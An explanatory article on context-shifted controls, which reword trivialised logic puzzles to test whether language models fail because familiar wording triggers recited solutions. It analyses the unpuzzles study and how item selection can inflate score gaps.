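# Context-Shifted Controls: Testing Whether a Model Fails Because of Wording or Because of Missing Reasoning

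## What is a context-shifted control?

A context-shifted control is a test that helps explain why a language model got a problem wrong. A researcher rewrites the problem with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic and answer, then gives it to the same model. If the model now answers correctly, it probably had the necessary reasoning, and something in the original wording got in the way. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to well-known logic puzzles.

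### Models, benchmarks and remembered answers

A language model is a program that learns from examples to write text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the numbers inside it so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. Further training rewards useful or correct outputs. To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Each problem is called an item, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right.

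Many recent models are also trained to "think", which means writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model without thinking answered "a sugar cube" and then invented reasons why a white cube might look dark. A thinking model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the riddle and settled on the coffee bean. Thinking has made models much better at mathematics and programming. But a model can also write out a remembered solution step by step, so the steps may not come from the problem it was given.

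Remembered solutions are common because benchmark problems are often on the public web. The presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data is called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce, for some of the tasks, the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number.

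Contamination is harder to spot when a model gives only an answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), researchers removed the models' written reasoning and asked for the answers. The models still got some mathematics problems right. They may have worked out the answers without writing anything down, or seen the problems before.

Memory can produce wrong answers too. In one popular riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the riddle no longer needs a trick. They removed the trick from 30 riddles in this way and tested nine models on both versions, with thinking switched off. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. In nine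 out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick.

The same team gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Some models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles. The better a model knew a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and to fail the altered version. Knowing the riddle well doesn't make it harder to count three days on from Friday, so the familiar phrasing seems to cause the failures.

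Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, call this kind of failure recitation. A model recites when it gives the remembered answer or solution to a familiar problem instead of working out the problem it was asked. Recitation is broader than memorisation, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines narrowly as near-exact retrieval of text the model has already processed. Such retrieval typically works only when the wording changes little, whereas a model that recites may follow an old solution in entirely new sentences.

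Developers use benchmark scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release, as OpenAI says it does. A score will overstate a model's ability if the model recited correct answers, and understate it if familiar wording led the model to wrong ones.

### One puzzle, three versions

The chameleon puzzle that Malek and colleagues use starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

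Communications of the ACM's *Puzzled* (2009) traces the puzzle to a mathematics competition in the autumn of 1984, while Bogomolny's *Chameleons of Three Colors* traces it to a 1985 issue of the magazine Kvant and lists several books that reprint it. The programming website GeeksforGeeks has a page, *Puzzle*, with the same colours, the same numbers and a worked solution. A model trained on web text has very probably been trained on it. This published version is the original item, meaning a benchmark problem or well-known puzzle as it first appeared, which may have been in the model's training data. Any changed version is an altered item.

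The answer to the original item is no. Each meeting removes one animal from each of two colours and adds two to the third. If two colours each lose an animal, the difference between their counts stays the same. If one loses an animal and the other gains two, the difference changes by 3. The difference between any two colours' counts therefore keeps the same remainder on division by 3 after any sequence of meetings.

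If all the animals ended up one colour, the other two counts would both be 0. Those two counts must then have differed by a multiple of 3 at the start, so they would have left the same remainder on division by 3. But 13, 15 and 17 leave three different remainders (1, 0 and 2), so the animals can never all be one colour.

Malek and colleagues then changed the 13 to a 15. With 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon, each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. The answer is now yes, and finding it doesn't require remainders. This is a trivialised item, which they call an "unpuzzle". It still looks like the original, but changing a few words or numbers has made its answer obvious.

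The third version changes the setting from the island to football. There are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third club. Can everyone end up supporting one club? The answer is again yes, because the Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off, and after 31 meetings all 111 fans support Chelsea. This is a context-shifted item, a rewrite that changes the setting and vocabulary of the item it is paired with, here the trivialised item, but keeps its logical structure and answer.

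| Version | Starting counts | Remainders on division by 3 | Can all become one kind? | Which kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original item | 13, 15, 17 | 1, 0, 2 | No | None |
| Trivialised item | 15, 15, 17 | 0, 0, 2 | Yes | Maroon only |
| Context-shifted item | 31, 31, 49 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Any of the three clubs |

The last column shows a small mismatch. The football fans can all end up supporting any of the three clubs, but the chameleons in the trivialised item can only end up maroon. Bogomolny states the general rule that a group can reach a single colour if, and only if, the counts of two colours leave the same remainder when divided by 3. When two counts differ by a multiple of 3, each meeting between the larger group and the third colour reduces the difference by 3, and once the two groups are equal they pair off. (If the third colour runs out on the way, one meeting between the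 two groups supplies two more.) Among the football fans, all three counts leave remainder 1, so any club is possible. Six meetings between Spurs and Chelsea fans leave 43 Arsenal, 43 Chelsea and 25 Spurs fans, and 43 meetings between Arsenal and Chelsea fans then turn everyone into a Spurs fan.

The mismatch does no harm here, because the question is only whether a single colour or club is possible. But it does raise the question of what "the same logic" means, since the two items share an answer and a short route to it but differ in some of their mathematics. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of paired science problems, sets a more formal standard. The two problems in a pair must come from different fields and have the same type of structure. Each piece of knowledge in one must correspond to exactly one piece in the other, so that swapping the pieces turns the first solution into the second,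 and the two problems may have no piece of knowledge in common. For example, a problem on the gas laws and one on how much light a solution absorbs could both be solved by recalling a formula, putting in the numbers and computing the result. The chameleon and football-fan problems would fail the last condition, since both need the same bit of counting. That overlap is an advantage for a context-shifted control, because if the rewrite required new facts, a model might fail it because it didn't know them.

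Two models' answers to the trivialised item show how familiarity with the original puzzle can mislead a solver. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used the remainder argument from the original and concluded that no single colour was possible, because it wrongly took the final count to leave a remainder of 1. The 47 chameleons leave 2, so an all-maroon island has remainders 0, 0, 2, the same as at the start. OpenAI's o1 carried out the same kind of argument correctly and answered yes, adding that the colour had to be maroon. Malek and colleagues still count its solution as faulty, with reason, since the remainders show only that nothing forbids an all-maroon island, not how to reach one. Neither answer gives the one-line solution, that the purple and yellow chameleons pair off.

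### Looking for a drop, looking for a recovery

Two easily confused kinds of experiment compare a problem with a rewritten version. In a perturbation test, the researcher alters original items, usually ones that models solve well, and looks for a drop in accuracy. In one original item used by Yan and colleagues, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered item, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. Across 158 such pairs, the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on the original items and 23% on the altered ones. The riddle experiment of Fascendini and colleagues is also a perturbation test.

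*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* describes what to expect from two kinds of edit. If the edit changes a problem's meaning but keeps its appearance, a model that relies on memory will tend to repeat its old answer, while a model that reasons will adjust. If the edit changes the words but keeps the meaning, the model that reasons should still answer correctly, while the one that relies on memory may fail. In both cases, the sign of memorisation is that the model does worse after the edit.

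A drop can have more than one cause. A model that reports a meeting time for cars driving apart may be reciting a memorised solution, or it may not understand problems without a solution, in which case it would fail this one in any wording. The context-shifted control tests the second possibility by rewording the item the model failed and checking whether the model then gets it right. A model that gets the trivialised chameleon problem wrong but the football fans version right can evidently pair off two equal groups, so its failure on the chameleons needs another explanation.

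The two experiments differ in their starting point. Suppose someone rewrote the original puzzle with 13 Spurs, 15 Arsenal and 17 Chelsea fans. The answer would still be no, but a model that had memorized the chameleon solution and could not have found it unaided might now fail. This rewrite would be a perturbation test, because the researcher started from a puzzle the model got right. The version with 31, 31 and 49 fans is a context-shifted control because it starts from an item that models tend to get wrong.

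The control is used to measure the wording gap, which is accuracy on the context-shifted items minus accuracy on the items they were rewritten from. On the puzzles of Malek and colleagues, for example, o1 scored 50% on trivialised items and 59% on their context-shifted versions, a wording gap of 9 points. A positive gap means the model did better without the familiar wording.

### Other things that move the scores

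A gap between two versions can have causes other than wording, and three of them need defining. The first is a selection effect, a difference in scores that arises because someone kept or dropped items according to whether models solved them. If a researcher produces 100 rewrites, discards the 40 that a model fails and reports the model's score on the rest, the rewrites will look easy whether or not the new wording helped.

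An extra demand is a skill that the altered item requires and the original did not. The football fans total 111 and the chameleons 47, a difference that hardly matters. A version with crowds in the billions would also test long addition, and a model could fail it for that reason alone. Wording can also add difficulty by allowing more than one reading. The altered cowboy riddle still ends by asking how this is possible, which a reader might fairly take as a hint that there is a trick.

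Models can also be inconsistent. They usually choose their words with some randomness, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they can give different outputs to identical inputs. The noise floor is how often a model's answer changes when nothing that matters has been changed. Fascendini and colleagues posed every riddle to every model ten times, which gives some idea of how much answers vary between attempts. A single attempt at each version cannot show whether a model that failed the island version and solved the football-fan version would do the same on a second try.

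## What did the unpuzzles experiment find, and could its choice of items explain the result?

Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known logic puzzles and brainteasers, including the chameleon puzzle, from Wikipedia and three puzzle and programming websites. They wrote a trivialised version of each puzzle by hand, ran ten models on both versions, and then reworded 64 of the trivialised items.

Their instructions to the writers include an example with 100 closed lockers. One person opens them all, a second closes every second locker, a third changes the state of every third locker, and so on until 100 people have passed. Ten lockers end up open, and working that out takes some number theory. In the trivialised item, only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 lockers open. Gemini answered 10 to both.

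### Scores on the originals and the trivialised items

Four people marked the answers, because some puzzles ask for a strategy, which a program cannot easily check. One of them judged each answer, and all four judged the ambiguous ones together. They looked only at the final answer, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning still counted. The team also tried using language models as markers, but they did poorly. When GPT-4o marked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, one of its two error rates was 80%.

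The table gives the percentage of the 97 items that each model got right.

| Model | Original items | Trivialised items | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
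| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |

Every model did worse on the trivialised items than on the originals. The paper's text reports drops ranging from 9.1 points for o3 to 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the scores in its table differ by 13.4 and 61.9 points. The four thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3, averaged 64% on the trivialised items, and the other six averaged 31%. The OpenAI and Anthropic versions date from June 2024 to April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all ten models tested.

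### Answers carried over from the original puzzle

We can't tell from a low score why a model failed, so the four annotators also read the solutions. They recorded "context corruption" when a solution contained wrong or superfluous material from the original puzzle or its solution, and "delirium" when the answer was wrong and the solution was nearly identical to the original puzzle's. They left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave an answer without showing much reasoning.

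One case of delirium comes from a famous question about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, which asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is a bank teller, since adding a condition can never make a description more probable. The trivialised item states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. o1 explained the classic fallacy at length and wrongly chose the bank teller.

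In another item, four people and their supplies, 290 kg in all, have to cross a river. The boat carries 100 kg in the original puzzle and 300 kg in the altered one, so one crossing is enough in the altered version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, noted that the total was within the limit, and then planned five crossings. A third item has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left. o1 answered that there were three ducks, as in the original riddle, and explained that "Chicken" was the nickname of one of them.

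A model can also recall the wrong puzzle. When asked how many socks to take from a dark drawer to have one for each foot, o1 gave the answer to a different sock puzzle.

The next table combines the annotators' counts with the number of wrong answers, which follows from the scores above.

| Model | Wrong answers out of 97 | Wrong, with context corruption | Of these, delirium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 73 | 40 |
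| GPT-4o | 78 | 63 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 51 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64 | 54 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 52 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 37 | 14 |
| o1 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| All eight | 477 | 392 | 214 |

About 82% of the wrong answers contained material from the original puzzle, and 45% were near-copies of its solution. Thinking reduced the number of errors but not the tendency to reuse the original. More than half of the errors of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were delirium, a higher share than for most non-thinking models. Corruption also appeared in 54 correct answers, such as o1's solution to the trivialised chameleon problem.

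### Rewording 64 of the trivialised items

To make the context-shifted items, the team started with 64 trivialised items whose answer is a number or a category. When the usual question was how to do something, they could ask for a quantity instead, such as the minimum number of crossings. They prompted o1 and a Gemini Flash model (version 2.0 according to the main text, 2.5 according to the appendix) to rewrite each item, then checked the results and edited some of them. Three quarters needed little or no editing.

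Nine models took all three versions of these 64 items. The table gives the percentages correct, the wording gap, and the gap as a share of the model's failures on the trivialised items. The paper does not calculate this last figure. GPT-4o, for instance, failed 67% of the trivialised items and had a wording gap of 19 points, so its share is 28%.

| Model | Original | Trivialised | Context-shifted | Wording gap | Share of failures recovered |
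|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 | 18% |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 20% |

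All nine models scored higher on the rewrites than on the trivialised items, by 5 to 19 percentage points. That is 3 to 12 of the 64 items, few enough for chance to matter. On average, the models failed 48% of the trivialised items and 38% of the rewrites, so the new wording removed a little over a fifth of the failures.

The share recovered is a net figure. A model that solved 15 items only in the new wording and 6 only in the old would show a gain of 9, the same as one that solved 9 more and lost none. The new wording may therefore have fixed more failures than the last column shows, while causing some new ones.

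Malek and colleagues conclude from these scores that the failures are at least partly due to memorisation of the originals, which fits the numbers. They also make the stronger claim that the failures come from the wording rather than from an inability to reason. The scores don't support that, because four fifths of the failures remained after rewording.

### What could explain the remaining failures?

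Seven of the nine models scored lower on the context-shifted items than on the hard originals. A model can recall the answer to an original but has to work out a rewrite, which could explain the lower scores. But the rewrites are meant to be obvious, so a model that only needed new wording should have solved nearly all of them.

Marking may account for some of the shortfall. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6 of the 97 original puzzles wrong when people marked its answers, but 18 of 64 wrong in the second set of scores. The 64 come from the 97, so the same answers under the same marking could not have produced both numbers. The figures for o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are inconsistent in the same way. The scores on the 64 items must come from new answers, stricter marking or differently phrased questions. If the marking rejected some correct answers, all three columns are too low and some of the "remaining failures"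 were not failures.

A model could also still recite a memorised solution after the rewording. The football fans change clubs by the same rule that the chameleons follow, so a model may recognise the puzzle from the rule alone. o1's answer about the socks suggests that a loose resemblance can be enough. Also, if a trivialised item was unclear or its official answer debatable, a reworded version with the same logic and answer probably has the same problem.

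Finally, some of these models failed easy tasks with no famous puzzle behind them. Elsewhere in the paper, the team asked models to count how often each of six words appeared in a long paragraph. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 25% of trials and GPT-4o in 30%, compared with 95% for o1. Models failed more as the task got longer, although counting to 30 requires no more insight than counting to three. A model that makes such errors will lose points on any version of a puzzle.

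### How the choice of items could create a gap

The instructions in the paper's appendix add a more serious difficulty, because models' answers helped to decide which items went into the test. Writers of trivialised items were told to choose puzzles to which models "readily provide you with the solution". After editing a puzzle, a writer had to check that large models got the new version wrong by using the original solution. If the models didn't make that mistake, the writer tried again. For the context-shifted items, by contrast, the model that wrote a rewrite had to solve it, and if it failed, the process started over.

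The originals and the rewrites were included because a model solved them, and the trivialised items because models failed them. This filtering alone would push scores in the same direction as both of the paper's main results, the drop from original to trivialised items and the recovery on the rewrites. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, calls scoring models on items chosen using their own outputs a form of circular analysis.

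An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a writer can phrase an easy problem in many ways, and the model solves half of the phrasings 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Nobody can predict which phrasings are the harder ones. Phrasings that resemble a famous puzzle are no harder than the rest, so the average solve rate is 70% with or without the famous wording, and the true wording gap is zero.

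Now suppose the writer of the trivialised items tests each draft on the model once and keeps only those it fails. Of 100 drafts, 50 are easier and 50 are harder, and the model fails 5 of the easier ones and 25 of the harder ones. The writer therefore keeps 30 drafts, 25 of them harder. The writer of the rewrites keeps the drafts that the model solves, which are 45 easier ones and 25 harder ones.

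| Drafts | Easier (solved 90% of the time) | Harder (solved 50% of the time) | Expected score on a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50 | 50 | 70% |
| Kept after one failure | 5 | 25 | 57% |
| Kept after one success | 45 | 25 | 76% |

The rewrites now beat the trivialised items by 19 points, which matches the largest gap in the experiment, even though the wording did not cause the difference. In general, if *m* is the average chance of success and *V* is the variance of the chances (the average squared distance from *m*), the expected gap is *V* / (*m*(1 − *m*)). Here that is 0.04 / 0.21, or 0.19. If all phrasings were equally hard, *V* would be 0 and the filters would create no expected gap.

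The 19-point figure depends on a new attempt at every item. If the answers used to select the items were also the ones scored, accuracy would be 0% on the trivialised items and 100% on the rewrites.

Selection could produce the gap in the real experiment with much less variation between phrasings than in the example. If models solved half of the phrasings 42% of the time and the other half 74% of the time, the same two filters would give expected scores of 52% and 62%, which are the nine models' averages on the trivialised and context-shifted items. The averages alone therefore can't rule out that selection caused the gap, though they don't prove it did.

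The calculation assumes that an item's difficulty comes from its wording, so that a rewrite's difficulty is independent of the trivialised item's. If some problems are harder than others in any wording, a rewrite inherits the difficulty of its trivialised item, and redoing it until the model succeeds once does not make it easier. The share of difficulty that comes from wording is unknown, as is the number of drafts the writers discarded, which would show how strongly the filters affected the selection.

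### Models that took no part in the filtering

Only some of the tested models can have influenced which items were kept, but the selection could still bias the others' results if they tend to fail on the same phrasings. In the invented example, a second model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the first would show the full 19-point gap even if it was never tested on the discarded drafts. If its weaknesses were unrelated to the first model's, it would show no gap. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' weaknesses, and the same spread of difficulty, the gap would be about 10 points.

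Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a measurement of this in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, a benchmark of everyday knowledge about Taiwan. They wrote 2,665 questions and published the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. The seven models averaged 73.2% on the full set and 57.9% on the published questions, a drop of 15 points. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used to select the questions, dropped 13 points, from 72.0% to 59.0%. These scores imply that it got about 95% of the discarded questions right, all of which the seven models had also answered correctly.

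The team also repeated the selection with one model left out each time, and the left-out models still lost between 8 and 15 points. The strongest, Mistral-Large-675B, lost the least. It was 21 points above the average of the six models that did the selecting, so a left-out model can avoid part of the loss if it is much better than the selecting models. The comparison with the unpuzzles is not exact, because knowledge questions differ in difficulty for reasons other than their wording.

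Filtering lowers the scores of the models that do it by an extra amount, which Li attributes to their own votes. Suppose a benchmark keeps the questions that fewer than half of a panel of models can solve. When one model's vote is decisive, the question stays if that model fails it and is removed if it succeeds, so its vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the penalty also appeared in answers that the same models gave in another prompt format. When half of the panel came from one model family, other members of that family, which had not voted, also did slightly worse.

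In the unpuzzles experiment, the two models identified in the main text as writers of the rewrites, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained 13 points on average, while the other seven gained 10. One would expect this if familiar wording hurts every model, but also if models largely agree about which phrasings are hard.

### What survives the selection effect?

The choice of items can inflate a difference in scores, but it cannot explain why a model would write that a chicken is a duck with a nickname. The recited solutions are direct evidence that remembered puzzles cause errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the right total for the river crossing it was given and still followed the plan from the original puzzle.

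How often this happens is less certain. The writers were told to look for items on which models reuse the original solution, so the finding that 82% of wrong answers showed context corruption comes from items chosen partly because they cause it. The Gemini 2.5 Pro results are a partial check, because the writers had probably finished many of the items before that model existed. The tested version dates from late March 2025, and the paper gives an access date of October 2024 for one of its source websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro still showed corruption in 34 of its 97 solutions, and 20 of those 34 were delirium.

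Other teams have found similar failures without discarding the items that models solved. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. They reworded a version when a model found an unintended but valid answer, which favours the models. With human marking, o3 solved 59.7% of the altered versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%, although the leading models were nearly perfect on the unaltered puzzles. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower here than on the trivialised items of Malek and colleagues, though the puzzles differ.

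The same team also turned 43 of its open-ended versions into closed questions, for instance by asking which of two explanations was more likely. The annotators tried each new question on the models and revised it until the answers converged or any remaining ambiguity was unrelated to the question's wording. Their definition of convergence included choosing the correct answer for the right reasons. Higher scores on these questions would be hard to interpret, because the annotators relied partly on the models' success to decide when a question was finished.

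The riddle experiment of Fascendini and colleagues comes closest to repeating the unpuzzles experiment on later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used all 30 pairs the team had written. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models with the largest drops. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed that the altered riddles no longer contained a trick, while each of the other eight models still looked for one in more than a third of its answers. The results probably understate what these models can do, because thinking was off and it had helped considerably on the trivialised puzzles. Neither this experiment nor that of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues includes context-shifted items, so they support the drop on altered puzzles but not the size of the recovery.

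### Benchmarks that search for failures

Some researchers filter on failure deliberately. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for a harder version of an existing test question with the same answer. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 11 variants of the question, and checks, some by the same model, reject variants that lose necessary information, look unrealistic or no longer run. The model under test answers each remaining variant ten times, and the lowest-scoring ones become the starting point for the next round. After four rounds, the method returns the lowest-scoring variant if its score is above zero and below the original question's.

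The team applied this to 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, which cover financial reports (FinQA), medical research (PubMedQA) and contracts (ContractNLI). For comparison, the same writing model rewrote each question once, with instructions to make it more challenging but without seeing how the tested model did on the new version. These are the percentage scores of Qwen3.5 397B, the largest model tested.

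| Benchmark | Original questions | One rewrite, no search | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 73.8 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| PubMedQA | 76.8 | 82.1 | 37.9 |
| ContractNLI | 71.4 | 69.6 | 60.0 |

Asking for a harder question barely lowered the scores, and raised them on PubMedQA. Searching for failures lowered them by 11 to 39 points. In one contract case, the selected variant added ceremonial opening clauses and an address for notices but left the operative terms unchanged, and the model's score fell from 10 out of 10 to 3.

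Chance could explain part of such a fall. Four rounds of 11 can produce at most 44 variants. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of the 44 correctly. With ten attempts at each, the lowest score would average about 37%, even though all the variants are equally hard. The real bias must be smaller, because the checks reject some variants and the model's ten answers to an original question mostly agreed. If a model always answers a question correctly, chance can't lower its score. Collecting new answers to each winning variant would show how much of the fall is real.

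Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured whether the variants are hard for other models. It is also uncertain whether the answers always remain correct. In one test, the automatic check had rejected 20 of 40 variants, but most human judges accepted 39 of the 40, so their verdicts provide little evidence about the check's accuracy. The check agreed with the authors' own verdicts on 18 of 21 other financial questions.

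A search like this is a reasonable way to find out whether some natural-looking wording defeats a model. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary wording does, and it would be a mistake to attribute the difference between the surviving questions and unfiltered ones to wording. The unpuzzles writers ran a small search of the same type by hand whenever they redid an item that models had solved.

### How to avoid the problem

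The simplest way to remove the false gap is to select the trivialised items and the rewrites by the same rule. A team can set the number of each in advance, check them for clarity and correct answers, and keep them all however the models perform. In the invented example, both sides then score 70%. If the team wants only items that models fail, it can apply that rule to the rewrites too, and both sides score 57%.

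Using separate models for filtering and testing helps less, because models tend to share weaknesses. Huang and colleagues publish the rules and difficulty data they used for selection, and a similar record would help here. If the writers kept their rejected drafts, anyone could score them too and see how much the filtering had changed the result.

New attempts at each item are necessary but not sufficient. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of self-improving models, selected mathematics problems that a model solved in roughly a quarter to three quarters of 8 attempts, then measured each one again with 128 new attempts. The average success rate was 52.2% in the selection runs and 55.2% in the new ones. The study counted all later changes from the new measurement, so luck in the first 8 attempts could not be mistaken for a gain or a loss. That works because the study follows the same problems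 over time. A context-shifted control compares two different sets of items, and if one set was chosen because models failed its items and the other because models solved them, measuring both again will reproduce the example's 19-point gap.

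## What does a gap between two versions show?

Suppose a team keeps every item it wrote, regardless of how models did on it, and models still score higher on the context-shifted items. Malek and colleagues say this would suggest that when a model fails a trivialised item but solves the rewrite, it failed because it had memorised the original puzzle, not because it couldn't reason about the problem.

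If a model fails the trivialised item but passes the rewrite, this suggests that the wording caused the failure, since a model without the necessary reasoning should fail both. A single pair is only weak evidence, because the model may have guessed the answer to the rewrite or failed the trivialised item for a reason unrelated to its wording. Wording can also cause a failure when the model has memorised nothing that resembles it.

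### Four possible outcomes

| Trivialised item | Rewrite | What the result supports | Rival explanations that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | The model can reach the answer in some wording, and the first wording hindered it | A lucky guess on the rewrite; a chance slip on the trivialised item; a rewrite that is easier or clearer |
| Fail | Fail | This change of wording doesn't remove the failure | Missing reasoning; recitation set off by the puzzle's rule, which both versions share; an obstacle common to both, such as the answer format; a wrong official answer |
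| Pass | Fail | The new wording hindered the model | A rewrite that is harder or unclear; a guessed or recited answer to the trivialised item; a chance slip on the rewrite |
| Pass | Pass | The model's success survives this change of wording | Lucky guesses; a habit of giving the same answer to everything; a faulty argument that ends in the right answer |

A model's failure on both versions is easy to over-interpret. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model can fail a single item because of an accident in generating the answer, an ambiguous question or a marking program that misreads the answer. It treats such a failure as an observation that still needs a diagnosis, and looks for weaknesses only across groups of similar items. A second failure on a rewrite makes an accident less likely, but it does not rule out a marking program that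 misreads both answers.

A model can also fail both versions because it is allowed too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation as many times as researchers allow before it answers. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. A researcher who stopped it early would have recorded a failure, and probably another on any reworded version.

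A model that passes the trivialised item but fails the rewrite may have recited a remembered answer. Some edits make a puzzle trivial without changing its answer, so the remembered answer is still correct for the trivialised item. The rewrite looks too different from the original puzzle for the model to recall that answer.

A wording gap is a net figure, so we can't tell from it how many pairs fall into each row. On the 64 reworded puzzles, o1 solved 6 more rewrites than trivialised items, but it could have failed anywhere from 0 to 26 problems in both wordings. We would need all four counts to know how many of its failures depend on the wording.

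### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim people base on a wording gap is that the model's performance depends on wording. A gap establishes this if it is larger than chance would produce and doesn't come from selection or a difference in difficulty.

A stronger claim is that performance suffers because the wording resembles a text the model knows. The gap alone can't show this, because models also do worse with some wordings that resemble no particular text. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) used a program to generate 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". A typical question says that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is correct that he will probably be there. Some negated questions began "Is it incorrect that...?" and others "Is it not correct that...?" The two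 phrasings literally mean the same thing, but across 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and 33.6% with "not correct".

That 19-point gap is as large as the largest in the unpuzzles experiment, but there is no famous puzzle about Savir for a model to recite. Hasan and colleagues suggest the cause is that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement.

To support the stronger claim, a researcher has to examine the failures themselves. The strongest evidence comes from failures that reproduce the original puzzle's answer along with its reasoning, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned five river crossings for a boat that could carry everyone at once. It also helps to show that a model fails more often on altered versions of the texts most familiar to it, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles. Further controls that change one feature of the wording at a time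 can narrow down the cause.

A wording gap can't support the strongest claim, that the model lacks general reasoning. If anything, it counts against that claim, since there is only a gap if the model solved some of the rewrites. Malek and colleagues argue from their experiment that the failures don't come from an inherent inability to reason, but they end by suggesting, from the same experiment, that models "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning". The two statements are easiest to reconcile if "reasoning" means solving the problem in some wording in the first, and solving it in a way that doesn't depend on the wording in the second.

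Failure on both versions also doesn't show that the model can't reason in general. Even if a researcher ruled out every shared obstacle, the result would show only that the model can't pair off two equal groups.

### How much does one correct answer prove?

Lucky guesses matter most when a question has only two possible answers, as the chameleon problem does. Suppose a model either can reason about such problems and gets 90% right, or guesses and gets 50% right, and both seem equally likely before the test. A correct answer is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as probable if the model can reason as if it guesses. One correct answer therefore raises the odds that it can reason from 1:1 to 1.8:1, or from a 50% chance to 64%.

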